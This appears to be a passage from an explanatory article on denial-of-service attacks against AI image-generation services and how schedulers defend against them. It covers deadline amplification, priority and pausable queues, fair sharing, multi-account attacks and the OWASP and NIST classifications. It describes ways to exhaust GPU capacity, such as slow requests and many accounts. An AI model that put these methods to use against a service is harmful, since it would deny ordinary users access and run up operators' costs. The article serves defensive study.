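A deadline limits the total time a request may take. Gu and colleagues derive the amplification factor at which a request misses it:

*A* > 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1)/*f*

*D* is the deadline, *T* is the ordinary latency and *f* is the share of that latency taken up by the stage under attack. Suppose an image normally takes 2 seconds, the denoising loop accounts for 94% of that time and the deadline is 10 seconds. The attack must then slow the loop more than 5.3-fold to make the request miss its deadline. If the request has already spent 7 seconds in a queue, only 3 seconds remain, and a factor of about 1.5 is enough. An attack too weak to cause missed deadlines on an idle service can therefore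 cause them on a busy one.

If a request cannot finish by its deadline, the service saves the most work by rejecting it before generation starts. Stopping it partway wastes the GPU time already used, unless the sampler has reserved a few steps to finish the picture. A deadline also does not limit how many slow requests a user can send, so an attacker could keep the GPUs busy with requests that each finish just before the deadline.

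### Keeping large jobs from blocking small ones

Separate queues can protect ordinary users without rejecting large jobs. In the example with a mean wait of 119 seconds, suppose the GPU always takes a 2-second request first if one is waiting, but never interrupts a job in progress. The formula for queues with priorities gives a mean wait of 6.4 seconds for the 2-second requests and about 320 seconds for the large, 10-second ones. The GPU does the same total work, but most of the delay now falls on the large jobs.

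If the GPU can also pause a large job, the wait for short requests falls to about 1.7 seconds. Diffusion models are well suited to pausing because, as Ye, Li and colleagues note, a service can stop after any denoising step and continue later from the same latent, which takes up at most tens of megabytes. Their system pauses video generation to run urgent image requests if the videos can still meet their deadlines. It completed up to 44% more requests on time than the best alternative they tested.

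Pausing also helps when the service cannot predict which requests will be slow. It can start every request in the short queue and move any that exceed the usual run time to the long queue. The attacker's requests would then mostly delay each other and the requests of ordinary users who need large images. If the service always runs short jobs first, a steady stream of them could keep those users waiting indefinitely. Ye, Li and colleagues found that this policy made many videos miss their deadlines.

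Fair scheduling divides GPU time between customers instead of between types of request. The system by Jiang and colleagues records the GPU time each customer has used for loading models, computing and moving data. When a GPU becomes free, the scheduler considers only customers whose totals are close to the lowest, and chooses among their requests by waiting time and remaining work. A customer who sends slower requests therefore gets fewer turns. Unlike a fixed quota, this does not leave GPUs idle when only one customer has work.

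An attacker can get around both quotas and fair shares by opening many accounts. If 100 users share the GPUs equally, an attacker who joins with one account gets about 1% of the capacity, but an attacker who joins with 100 accounts gets half. In the GateDrain simulations, the researchers tested a defence that gives verified users priority and reserves part of the queue for them. Adding a shared limit for all unverified users cut the 99th-percentile delay for ordinary users from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but it also raised the refusal rate for legitimate unverified requests to the large model from 2.8% to 52.1%.

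In that system, a refused user still got the small model's answer, much as in an image cascade under load. A service with only one model would have to refuse the request or offer a smaller image generated in fewer steps.

### How OWASP and NIST classify the threat

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, calls this kind of problem "unbounded consumption". Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* applies the term to language-model applications that don't stop users from making too many or too demanding requests. The term covers denial of service and "denial of wallet", where the attacker runs up the operator's bill. It also covers copying a model through repeated queries, which need not slow the service.

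OWASP recommends limits on input size, request rates, run time and the number of queued actions. It also advises operators to let a service degrade gradually under heavy load instead of failing completely. This guidance does not specifically address image generators, but the measures suit them too.

Unbounded consumption moved from tenth place to sixth in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of the ten main risks, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The list covers all language-model applications, so the higher rank is not evidence that attacks on image services have become more common.

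*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, classifies attacks by the attacker's goal. In slides about this work, Vassilev defines an "availability breakdown" as disrupting timely and reliable access to a model, and an integrity violation as causing incorrect output. Filling the queue with slow image requests is an availability attack. The prompts by Du and colleagues that make a mountain disappear are integrity violations, because the service still delivers a picture on time, but an incorrect one.
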